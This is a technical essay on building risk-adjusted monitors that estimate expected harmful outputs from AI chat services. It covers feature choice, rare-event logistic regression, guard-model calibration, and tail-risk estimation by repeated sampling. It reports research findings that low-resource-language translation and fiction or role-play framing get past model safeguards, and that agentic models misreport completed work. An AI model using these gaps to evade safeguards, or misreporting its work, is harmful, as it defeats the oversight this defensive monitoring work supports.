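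A risk predictor that ignores the conversation history, and so scores the tenth turn like the first, will probably underestimate the later turn's risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model, without a system prompt, responded harmlessly to 99.28% of single requests posing a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. For child safety, the figures were 100% and 86%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a long conversation offers many chances to fail, a simulated user was steering it, and the two tests used different grading rules.

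An operator can calculate two expected counts of harmful outputs. The first uses the full history and helps test whether the current system handles a given conversation as the reference system would have. The second predicts the total for the whole conversation from the opening request alone, so the system's replies cannot change it. In the example, the ratio of observed to expected harmful outputs stays at 1 for the first count but rises well above 1 for the second, so the operator can tell that the problem starts earlier in the conversation. Later user messages and conversation length belong only in the first count because both depend partly on the system's replies.

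Tests that replay old conversations have the same limits as the first count. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had newer OpenAI models rewrite only the final response. The earlier turns stay as the old models wrote them, so this test can't detect a new model that leads conversations astray.

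### Task type

A classifier sorts each request into one of several fixed categories, such as coding, health advice or role-play, and the risk model gives each category its own weight. System cards provide some evidence that these weights should differ a lot. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without a system prompt on harmful requests in 16 policy areas. The model failed on 3.66% of requests overall, 0.72% of those about suicide and self-harm, and none of those about child safety. Its failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play, so the form of a task matters as well as its subject.

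The weights are specific to one reference system. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's earlier system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal substances, compared with under 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This category accounts for almost all of the difference between their overall failure rates of 2.16% and 0.73%. If Opus 4.6 had been the reference system, Mythos Preview's observed failures (O) in this category would have been more than five times the expected number (E).

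Evaluators chose every request in these tests because it was harmful, so the tests don't measure how often people ask for something dangerous while coding or writing stories. A weight fitted to real traffic also reflects that frequency.

Agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, need at least one category of their own. Sheahan and Carroll used public chat conversations to predict how often models misbehave in production. Their prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure associated with agentic work, such as misreporting completed work, than for the other kinds. The public chats contained little agentic work, but they were also two to three years old, which may explain part of the gap.

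Classifier errors can undo much of the adjustment. In the earlier example, 1% of the service's requests are risky, and harm rates are 200 per 100,000 for risky requests and 2 for ordinary ones. If a classifier recognises 90% of the risky requests but also labels 1% of the ordinary ones as risky, more than half of the requests it labels risky are ordinary, and the average risk in that group is 96 per 100,000 instead of 200. When the risky share of traffic doubles, the true harm rate rises from 3.98 to 5.96 per 100,000, but the expected rate rises only to 4.82. The model accounts for 42% of the increase, and O/E reaches 1.24 although the system is unchanged.

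Labels made from whole exchanges are worse because they can depend partly on the response, which the rule forbids. For example, a classifier that reads the whole exchange might file a question about medication doses under health advice if the system answered it, but under self-harm if the system replied with a crisis line.

### Language

Language is usually coded as the detected language of the user's message, with a separate indicator for messages that mix languages. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training is particularly likely to degrade on prompts that mix languages or use lower-resource languages, meaning those with little text to train on.

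*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, reports that Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which raised the rate at which the prompts got past one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer models still show a large gap between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models in 23 languages and found that the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

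Among languages with plenty of training data, the differences are much smaller. The summary of the Mythos Preview card describes them as minimal across seven widely spoken languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government testers from several countries gave two open-weight models prompts translated into ten languages. Human annotators found that acceptable responses stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. An operator may therefore need only one weight for all the languages with plenty of training data, and several for those with less.

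Refusal rates exaggerate the difference in harm between languages, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Vij and colleagues found more gibberish and invented facts in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili responses. A garbled recipe for a poison counts as a failed refusal, but it may not meet the written definition of harm.

A fitted language weight may also reflect the grader's errors. When Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with human annotators, the two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful content, which the judge tended to miss. A risk model trained on that judge's labels would underestimate the risk of Japanese requests. An operator needs human labels in a language before interpreting its weight.

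### User history

Medicare, the US public health insurer, has long used patients' histories to predict mortality. According to Harvard Medical School's *New Coding Approaches Improve Mortality Risk Models*, its models combine the patient's current condition with diagnoses and procedures from the previous 12 months. For an AI service, the equivalent is a count of flags on the account over a fixed period. Accounts too new to have a history need a separate category, because recording them as having zero flags would treat them the same as accounts with five years of good standing.

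Account flags are a plausible feature, since someone who asked for weapon designs last week is more likely than most people to ask for them again. However, there is much less published evidence that flags predict harmful outputs than there is for language, so an operator would have to measure the effect from its own logs. It should also treat different kinds of flag separately, because a plain count would rate ten flags for swearing above one for a question about nerve agents. Harvard Medical School notes a similar problem in Medicare's models, where common diagnosis codes can overwhelm rare ones when they are grouped together.

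Some flags also break the timing rule. If the operator flags an account whenever the system gives it a harmful output, a system that gets worse will produce more flagged accounts and raise next month's E. Flags avoid most of this problem if an unchanging classifier raises them based only on the user's prompts.

Bans cause a different problem. Suppose that accounts with past flags send 10,000 requests a month. Half of these requests come from persistent abusers, with a risk of 300 per 100,000 requests, and half come from people who once triggered a filter by accident, with a risk of 20 per 100,000, so the average is 160. New accounts send another 100,000 requests, with a risk of 3 per 100,000. The observed count (O) and expected count (E) for the two groups combined are both 19.

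The operator then bans the persistent abusers, who open new accounts and carry on as before. O is still 19. The 5,000 requests that remain from flagged accounts add 8 to E and the 105,000 from new accounts add 3.15, so E falls to about 11 and the ratio rises to 1.7, even though the same users are sending the same requests to the same system. An operator that uses account history therefore has to refit the model when its ban policy changes, as it would after a change of grader.

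### Prompt risk scores

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually with a probability attached. The risk model uses a prompt's score, s, as a feature because the score is not itself p. The most natural form for this feature is the score's log-odds, log(s/(1−s)).

Guard models are poorly calibrated even for their own task. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They measured expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. The best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Its error rose to 34.9 points on prompts written to defeat safeguards, although it still classified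 them well.

Later guards are better, but their scores are still too inaccurate to use uncorrected. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 8.75 points for its own LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. Using a second model to predict when a guard is right has not solved the problem either. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best combination was off by an average of 20.6 points on 13 datasets that the second model had not trained on.

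LLaDA-Guard converts its score to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe prompts are equally common, and this assumption is one source of error. A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely under the "unsafe" hypothesis as under the "safe" one. If only 1 prompt in 100 is unsafe, the correct probability that the prompt is unsafe is 9/(9 + 99), or about 8%.

Fitting the score's weight to outcomes corrects this sort of error, just as the UK heart centre corrected the level of the Parsonnet score by fitting two numbers, but it can't add information that the score lacks. On one of Liu and colleagues' test sets, most verdicts from three of the guards had a confidence above 90%. If a guard gives nearly all ordinary requests the same score, the score can't rank them, and ordinary requests may account for half of all the harm.

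Refitting also fails when the score responds to something other than harm risk, such as alarming wording. Lek and colleagues report that WildGuard correctly passed only 77% of a set of harmless prompts with such wording, for example how to kill a mosquito. An increase in mosquito questions during a hot summer could by itself raise E, and a real deterioration could then go unnoticed.

Changing the guard version changes what the feature means. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard the one-word prompt "unsafe". The first version gave an 82% probability that the prompt was unsafe, the second 17% and the third 47%. If the risk model multiplies the score's log-odds by 0.5, moving from the first version to the second would divide the predicted odds of harm for this prompt by almost five. A one-word prompt is an extreme case, but newer versions are not always better. On a moderation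 benchmark published by OpenAI, Lek and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 separated safe from unsafe prompts less well than Llama Guard 3. An operator should keep a frozen copy of the guard for risk prediction, even after upgrading the guard used for blocking. If it has to switch, it should rescore the reference period's prompts with the new version and refit the risk model.

The guard model that supplies the prompt risk score should not also grade the outputs. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single blank space, which can't be harmful, and ran Llama Guard 3 on them. It gave an average probability of 63% that the blank was safe when the prompt was safe, and 16% when the prompt was unsafe. Its rating of a response therefore partly reflects its rating of the prompt. If one such guard did both jobs, its prompt scores would appear to predict harm better than they do.

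### Combinations with almost no data

A basic logistic model assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor, whatever the other features are. An *interaction* is a departure from this assumption. Vij and colleagues found one on privacy. English generally did slightly better than the other languages, but on privacy it did worse than the best of them, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A logistic model with a single weight for English can't represent both results.

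Prompt scores probably interact with language too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* used a model's internal activations to score how harmful prompts were. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts could still be distinguished from harmless ones, but all the scores shifted downwards. If a guard model's scores shift in the same way, a score of 0.3 in Igala, a low-resource Nigerian language, indicates more danger than 0.3 in English.

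Most combinations of these features are so rare that their risk is hard to measure. If 1 request in 10,000 is in Igala and 1 in 1,000 is about illegal drugs, and the two are independent, a service with a million requests a month will receive an Igala question about drugs once every ten months on average. Even if 1% of those questions led to harmful output, the first case would take about 80 years.

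Deliberate testing helps, but small tests leave refusal rates very uncertain. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, with 14 prompts per language. The gap between English and Igala is too big to be chance. The gap between Hausa and Igala amounts to less than one prompt, and five refusals out of 14 are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%.

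Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each combination's own record and ignoring it. The operator first fits a model without the interaction, then multiplies its prediction for each combination by

(O + k) / (E + k)

where O and E are the observed and expected counts for that combination in the reference period. The constant k sets how much evidence it takes to move away from the simple model. A value of 4 suits combinations whose true multipliers differ from 1 by about 0.5 in a typical case, and the operator can estimate k from the combinations that have plenty of data.

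| Combination | E | O | O/E | Multiplier with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 40 | 200 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Rare, some harm | 0.4 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Rare, no harm | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Pooling keeps estimates for rare combinations close to the simple model's predictions. If that model gives Igala the average weight for all languages, it will predict too little harm, and so will the pooled estimate. Starting Igala from the average for languages with similarly little online text is safer, because *LSR* found that refusals fell roughly in line with the amount of text a language has online.

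### Whether to adjust for a factor at all

Suppose that requests in well-resourced languages end in harm 3 times per 100,000 and those in low-resource languages 12 times. A risk model that includes language predicts 12 for the second group, so the ratio of observed to predicted harm is 1. Speakers of those languages could be harmed four times as often for years without the chart signalling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes this as people receiving less protection because they ask in their own language. Adjusting for language builds the difference into the standard and makes it look acceptable.

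The argument for including language is that the mix of languages in traffic can change. If the share of requests in low-resource languages grows from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 3.9 to 4.8 per 100,000. Without language in the model, O/E rises to 1.23 and the operator starts looking for a fault in a system that hasn't changed. If this happens every time the service expands into a new country, staff will learn to ignore the chart.

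Adjusting for language hides less harm than adjusting for earlier assistant turns. The reference period fixes the language weights, so if the system later gets worse in Igala, O still rises above E. The adjustment hides only weaknesses that were already there in the reference period. Adjusting for a feature the system can influence, such as earlier assistant turns, also hides new harm, so the rule excludes such features from any count meant to detect that harm.

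One reply to the objection is to report results for each group separately. For languages, the operator can calculate E a second time as if every request were in a well-resourced language, keeping the other features the same. Low-resource languages then have an O/E ratio of 4, which makes the gap visible, whereas with the original E the ratio for every language would be 1. The operator can recalculate E this way for any factor where it thinks users deserve equal treatment.

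This works less well for small groups. A language with 5,000 requests a month and a risk of 12 per 100,000 has about one harmful output every seven weeks, so even a fourfold gap would take about a year to show. People can also easily get used to a bad ratio that looks the same every month, whereas a signal on a chart makes somebody investigate.

On balance, the model behind the alarm should include language, provided that the operator also publishes the second ratio and sets a target for reducing it. There is less reason to exclude task type than language. In any language, a question about illegal drugs is harder to answer safely than one about spreadsheets, whereas a system's weakness in Igala comes largely from how the developer trained it.

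| Candidate feature | Final before the system acts? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task category, from the user's message alone | Yes, with a frozen classifier | Include |
| Task category, from the whole exchange | No, the response affects it | Exclude |
| Language of the user's message | Yes | Include, and also report E without the language difference |
| Earlier assistant turns | For this turn, yes; for the conversation, no | Only in the count that takes the history as given |
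| Flags on the user's past prompts | Mostly, but bans change who remains | Include, with new accounts as a separate category |
| Flags for past harmful outputs | No, the system helped to cause them | Exclude |
| Prompt score from a frozen guard model | Yes | Include, with a fitted weight |
| A filter's decision to block the prompt | No, the filter is part of the system | Exclude |
| Risk score from the opening words of the response | No | Exclude |

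## Fitting the model to logged traffic when harms are rare

Once the operator has chosen its features, it uses logistic regression, the same method that produced EuroSCORE, to estimate a weight for each one from past traffic. Each row of the data represents one request and contains its feature values and a label, which is 1 if the grader judged the response harmful and 0 if not. Fitting is difficult because only about 40 rows in a million have a label of 1.

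### From graded logs to predicted risks

The operator first chooses a reference period in which the model, safeguards, standing instructions and grader did not change. A long period supplies more harmful outputs and averages out seasonal changes, but recent traffic is more like future traffic. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long window for their ChatGPT forecasts and later suspected that recent traffic would have worked better. They also left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments. A risk model fitted to such a sample would predict risk poorly for requests with attachments, so the reference traffic should include every kind of request the chart will monitor.

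Next, the operator grades every response from the period, or a random sample, with the same procedure that will later produce the observed count. Responses regenerated from a saved copy of the reference system can add further labels. The operator then fits

log(p/(1−p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α and βs that make the logged labels as probable as possible. At the solution, every weight satisfies an equation of the form

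Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

where yᵢ is the label of request i, pᵢ its fitted risk and xᵢⱼ its value on feature j. The intercept α behaves like a feature that always equals 1, so the fitted risks add up to exactly the number of harmful outputs in the data. For a yes/no feature such as "coding task", they also add up to the number of harmful outputs among coding tasks.

E therefore equals O over the reference period, both in total and within each category that has its own weight. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) relies on the same property to keep an advertising model's average prediction close to the true average. The equality may not hold for combinations of features or for traffic after the reference period.

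For that reason the operator also checks the model on requests it was not fitted to, preferably from later weeks, keeping all turns of a conversation on the same side of the split. If the operator holds out a fifth of the million requests, that part will contain about eight harmful outputs. A count of eight typically varies by about three by chance, so the check will reveal only large errors. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The operator divides the requests into five parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other four, which tests the predictions against all 40 harmful outputs. Checking calibration at such low probabilities requires special methods, but it is worthwhile because a badly fitting model can make monitoring less reliable. According to *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (2019), such a model can double a surgical chart's false alarm rate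 or hardly affect it, depending on the mix of patients.

### Forty events for all the coefficients

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when events are rare, the precision of the fitted weights depends on the number of events, not the number of rows. A million rows can therefore be too little data if very few of them record a harm. Each additional harmless answer to a recipe request adds almost no information, because that outcome was almost certain in advance.

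*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) reports a simulation in which the data grew from a thousand rows to a million while the average number of events rose only from 32 to 256. The total variance of the estimated weights fell by a factor of about nine, much closer to the eightfold rise in events than to the thousandfold rise in rows.

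If the logged traffic contains 40 harmful outputs and the model has no features, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√40, or 0.16. For an observed rate of 4 per 100,000, the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.5 per 100,000. Adding one feature that separates ordinary from risky requests, as in the earlier two-group example, leaves about 20 harmful outputs in each group. The standard error of the log risk ratio is then √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32, so an estimated hundredfold difference has a 95% interval from 54-fold to 186-fold.

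Every further feature has to be fitted to the same 40 events from a million graded requests. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per coefficient, which would allow four coefficients. EuroSCORE had nearly 700 deaths for 17 factors, or about 40 per factor. At that ratio, the million requests would support one coefficient.

A modest risk model might have nine weights for task categories, three for language groups, two for account history and one for a prompt risk score. By the rule of thumb, fitting these 15 weights takes 150 harmful outputs, or 3.75 million graded responses if the harm occurs in 4 of every 100,000. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. At the same rate per conversation, the harm would appear about 52 times in that sample, an average of 13 times per deployment.

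### Discarding most of the harmless requests

Because harmless rows carry so little information, the operator can drop most of them. It keeps every harmful case and a random fraction f of the rest. This multiplies the odds of harm by 1/f for every kind of request, so the βs remain valid and only the intercept is wrong. The correction is

true log-odds = fitted log-odds + ln f

With f = 1/1000, ln f is −6.9. A fitted risk of 5% means odds of 0.0526. The correction divides these odds by 1,000, which gives a risk of about 5.3 per 100,000. An operator who forgot the correction would overstate this request's risk by a factor of about 950.

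King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the method to political scientists, whose data on international conflict covered 303,814 pairs of countries with only 1,042 at war. They write the correction in terms of the share of events in the population, τ, and in the sample, ȳ, subtracting

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

from the fitted intercept, which comes to the same thing. They estimate that the design can save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data.

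An AI operator can't get most of that saving. Political scientists can start from a list of wars, but an operator has to grade outputs to find the harmful ones. Discarding harmless requests therefore saves only the work that comes after grading, such as running a frozen guard model and a task classifier over a million old prompts.

King and Zeng also advise against keeping more than roughly two to five non-events per event, because the extra ones add little. That is too few when a feature has a very strong effect. In the two-group example, f = 1/1000 leaves about 1,000 harmless requests, or 25 for each harmful one, but only ten of the harmless requests come from the risky group. This raises the standard error of the log ratio from 0.32 to 0.45. Keeping one in 50 of the risky group's harmless requests instead adds about 190 rows and lowers the standard error to 0.33.

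Unequal fractions need a separate correction for each row. If πᵢ is the probability that the operator kept harmless request i, the model for the sampled data becomes

fitted log-odds = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − ln πᵢ

and the operator leaves out the last term when it predicts risk for live traffic. The alternative is to weight each harmless row by 1/πᵢ, so that a request kept with probability 1/50 counts as 50. Wang finds that the corrected, unweighted fit is the more precise of the two when the model has the right form. King and Zeng note that weighting holds up better when the form is wrong, although standard software then reports misleading standard errors.

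Storing requests is inexpensive, so the operator can keep enough harmless ones to make the difference in precision negligible. That favours weighting, because a logistic model of user requests is certain to be somewhat wrong, and a weighted fit still estimates the same coefficients as a fit to the complete log. Copying the harmful cases to balance the data is worse. According to Wang, it takes more computation and can make the estimates less precise.

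### The precedent in online advertising

Advertising companies have long predicted rare events for individual requests. When someone searches on Google, an auction decides which advertisements to show, based partly on the probability that the person will click on each one. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt et al., 2013) describes the system that predicts this probability, a logistic regression with billions of coefficients that makes many billions of predictions a day. The bids depend on the probability itself, just as E does.

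Wang, Zhang and Wang tested ways of discarding non-clicks on more than 0.3 trillion records of advertisements, with about one click for every 80 non-clicks. They had to drop 80% of the non-clicks at random to store the data. They then thinned the rest, either uniformly or by keeping a non-click more often when a pilot model had predicted a higher chance of a click. When they kept 1–5% of the original non-clicks, the second method gave clearly better predictions. Correcting the log-odds for the discarded non-clicks worked better than weighting the ones they kept, especially when they kept less than 1%. They judged the results by the area under the ROC curve, which shows that the corrected models ranked advertisements well but not whether the predicted probabilities were too high or too low overall.

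Other advertising systems correct the overall level of their predictions in a separate step. *Regularized Adversarial Sampling and Deep Time-aware Attention for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019) describes a system that selects its negative examples in a way that makes its predicted click rates too inaccurate for bidding. To correct them, the system sorts the scores into many narrow bands and estimates the click rate in each band, taking into account the real proportion of clicks. An AI operator with 40 harmful outputs would have enough data for perhaps two or three bands.

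*Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) uses a formula that would suit an AI operator better. The system keeps one display in 100 and divides the resulting odds of a purchase by 100. This division is the ln f correction in another form, though the paper calls its version a rough approximation that is accurate only on average.

Advertising shows that the calculations work at enormous scale, but it has much more data on the event being predicted. Clicks are about 300 times as common as harmful outputs at a rate of 4 per 100,000, and the system records them without a grader. Wang, Zhang and Wang set aside 1% of their data for testing, and that 1% still contained tens of millions of clicks. At the harm rate above, 1% of a million graded requests would contain, on average, 0.4 harmful outputs.

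### Categories with no recorded harm

Suppose a language accounts for 50,000 requests in the reference period and has a true risk of 4 per 100,000. The operator should expect two harmful outputs, but has a 14% chance of finding none. If it finds none, maximum likelihood gives the language a predicted risk of zero, which requires a weight of minus infinity, a problem statisticians call *separation*.

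*Regression and other stories section14.6* (2026) models support for the Republican candidate using polls from four American election years. In three of those years, the weight for black respondents lies between −1 and −4. In 1964, when no black respondent in the sample planned to vote Republican, the software returned a weight of −16.83 with a standard error of 420.

Firth's method avoids separation by maximising

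log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

where L is the likelihood and |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. With a single yes/no feature, the method is equivalent to adding half a harmful output and half a harmless one to each group. The language with no recorded harm therefore gets a risk of 0.5 in 50,000, or 1 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues apply the same half-count when they compare rates, so that a category with no recorded misbehaviour doesn't make the ratio infinite. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports simulations in which Firth's estimates seemed unbiased even with small samples and very few events.

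For monitoring, the half-counts create a new problem because they add up. With Firth's penalty, the equation for the intercept becomes

Σ pᵢ = O + Σ hᵢ(½ − pᵢ)

where hᵢ measures how much request i influences the fit, and the hᵢ sum to the number of coefficients, k. When every pᵢ is tiny, E exceeds O by about k/2. A model with 15 weights and an intercept, fitted to 40 harmful outputs, would predict 48. The system could then get 20% worse before O reached E. The operator can fix this by keeping Firth's βs and re-estimating α alone, so that the predicted risks again sum to 40.

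The best-known argument for correcting ordinary logistic regression is King and Zeng's claim that it underestimates the probability of rare events. They propose two adjustments, which the simplest case makes easy to follow. With no features and 40 harmful outputs in a million, they put the bias of the intercept at about −0.5/40. Removing it raises the estimate to 40.5 per million. They then add

(0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V

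to allow for uncertainty, where V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. This brings the estimate to 41.

But 40 per million was already an unbiased estimate of the rate. King and Zeng's correction removes a bias in the log-odds, which can exist even when the estimated rate is unbiased, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. The correction is probably worth making to interpret the weights, but for estimating E it should be skipped or, as with Firth's method, followed by resetting the intercept.

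Shrinkage handles the language with no recorded harm more realistically. It builds the earlier partial pooling of rare combinations into the fit itself. It assumes that the languages' weights scatter around a common value μ with standard deviation σ, and maximises

log L(β) − Σ (βⱼ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The penalty acts roughly like the pooling constant k, with k = 1/σ², so σ = 0.5 gives k = 4, as before. If similar languages have a risk of 4 per 100,000, the language gets a multiplier of (0 + 4)/(2 + 4) and a risk of about 2.7 per 100,000. The true risk was 4 per 100,000, which maximum likelihood estimated as 0 and Firth's method as 1. The total also stays correct as long as the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept.

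Google's click model needs shrinkage too. McMahan and colleagues report that in some of their models, half of the distinct features occur only once in billions of training examples. They also found that nearly all weights lie between −2 and 2, so a single feature rarely changes the odds of a click by more than a factor of about seven. A hundredfold difference in odds between ordinary and risky requests corresponds to a weight of 4.6, well outside that range. An operator should therefore shrink the weights for languages and minor task categories, but shrink those for the few features it knows to be strong much less, or not at all.

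### Logs graded only where a classifier raised a flag

Grading is expensive, so an operator may have labels only for responses that an automatic classifier flagged. If the operator treats all unflagged responses as harmless, the risk model learns where the classifier detects harm well as much as where harm occurs.

In the earlier language example, the true risk is 3 per 100,000 in well-resourced languages and 12 in low-resource ones. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the harmful outputs in the first group but only 20% in the second, for which it had less training data. Both groups then have 2.4 recorded harms per 100,000, so the fitted weight for language is zero even though the true risk differs fourfold.

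Leaving out the unflagged responses doesn't help, because the model then estimates the chance of harm among flagged responses, which may be several per cent. Adding ln f can't correct this, because the operator didn't discard the harmless cases at random. King and Zeng describe the same mistake in medicine. A study that takes its liver cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy subjects from the general population also unintentionally selects for people who seek medical care.

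The operator can fix this by also grading some unflagged responses, chosen at random with a known probability. If the classifier used only the prompt, its score can be a feature and the fit needs no weights, because, as King and Zeng point out, ordinary logistic regression remains valid under random sampling within groups defined by the features. If the classifier used the response, the flag depends on the outcome and can't be a feature. Each graded row, harmful or not, then needs a weight of 1/π, where π is its probability of being graded.

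Suppose a classifier of the second kind flags 10,000 of a million responses, and 30 of those are harmful, as are ten of the 990,000 it passes. The operator grades every flagged response and one in 50 of the rest, so it counts each harmful response it finds among the unflagged as 50. Over many such samples, its estimate averages 40, which is the correct total. But the 19,800 unflagged responses it grades contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average. About 82% of the time, the operator finds none and estimates 30. Otherwise, it estimates 80 or more.

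Grading one in five would mean reading 198,000 unflagged responses, and the estimate would still typically be off by about seven. Known sampling probabilities remove the bias, but a harm that the classifier nearly always misses still takes a lot of grading to measure. Sampling more heavily from responses that the classifier scored just below its threshold helps. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations, which is to oversample likely failures and correct for it afterwards.

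This works only if the operator records π when it draws the sample, along with any change of threshold during the period. If some kind of response had no chance of being graded, weighting cannot recover its risk. Wang, Zhang and Wang therefore set a minimum sampling probability for every record, and found that a moderate minimum gave better predictions than a very small one.

### A points score, a logistic model or a neural network

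The operator can predict each request's risk with a points score, the logistic model itself, or a large neural network that takes the request directly as input.

| | Points score | Logistic model | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Anyone can check a prediction by hand | Each weight has a meaning and a standard error | Hard to explain why a request got its risk |
| Stability | High, with few numbers to estimate | Good if events are plentiful or weights are shrunk | Retraining can change individual predictions |
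| Calibration | Needs a fitted conversion to probability, and rounding adds error | Matches the reference total and each included category | Often needs a further calibration step |

The original EuroSCORE added percentages, but a points score can multiply odds instead. If each point doubles the odds, a request with five points has 32 times the risk of one with none, or 64 per 100,000 instead of 2. Rounding a feature's weight to whole points changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.4. Such a score makes the most sense when the operator has to justify its expected count to a regulator or outside auditor, or has too few harmful outputs to fit much more than the overall level.

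A neural network can find patterns in the text of a request that no list of features contains, such as a new way of disguising a question about weapons, but it needs a lot of training data. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) describes a click-prediction model with billions of weights that trains on more than 100 billion examples. The probabilities that large models predict also tend to need correction after training. *Posterior Probability Matters* (2022) adds a step to an advertising network to recalibrate its predictions separately for each value of a chosen field. In a week of live testing, this raised the purchase rate by about 5% over another calibration method, which is indirect evidence that the other method's probabilities were still inaccurate.

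Advertisers often combine the approaches. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that feeding the output of decision trees into a logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%. Wang, Zhang and Wang used a neural network to condense over 5,000 inputs into 256 features, then fitted a logistic regression to those features.

Forty harmful outputs are far too few to fit even 256 weights, but the prompt risk score from a frozen guard model applies the same idea with a single weight. A logistic model with that score and a handful of other features is probably the best choice until the operator has several hundred graded harms. A network trained directly on harmful outputs would need many thousands of them. At 4 per 100,000 responses, collecting even 10,000 would require grading 250 million responses.

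## Measuring a prompt's risk by generating many responses

An operator with only forty harmful outputs in its logs can generate more data by sending a saved prompt to a saved copy of the reference system k times and grading every response. If y responses are harmful, y/k is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it is harmful.

The copy must use the same filters, standing instructions and temperature as the real service. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a low setting makes unlikely responses even rarer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

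### What a run of harmless responses proves

If a prompt's true risk is p, the chance that k independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

| Responses, all harmless | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,951 |
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 150,000 | 2 |

Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version of this bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives about 3.7/k. With either version, an operator needs well over 100,000 harmless responses to show that one prompt is no riskier than an ordinary request, whose risk is 2 per 100,000. To measure a risk of that size to within about a third, the operator needs about ten harmful responses, which takes about 500,000 responses in total.

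Short tests can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 openly harmful questions to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such questions. They first took one response per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0.

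| Model | Questions with a harmful single response | Questions with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The grader may have wrongly flagged some of these responses as harmful. It was a small language model, and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would flag 63% of questions at least once. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's false alarm rate was much lower, at most about 2 per 100,000 on that model's responses. But the entire risk of an ordinary request is also 2 per 100,000, so people still have to check the flags.

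### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed by sampling from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then correcting for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate of a prompt's risk is

(1/k) × Σ h(r) × P(r) / P*(r)

where the sum runs over the k responses r from the altered copy, h(r) is 1 if the grader judges r harmful and 0 if not, P(r) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that response, and P*(r) is the probability that the altered copy would. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the operator can calculate P and P* by multiplying these together.

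Suppose the altered copy gives 100 harmful responses out of 500, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered copy as under the original. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful response, so the 100 add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. If the original model had generated the 500 responses, probably none would have been harmful.

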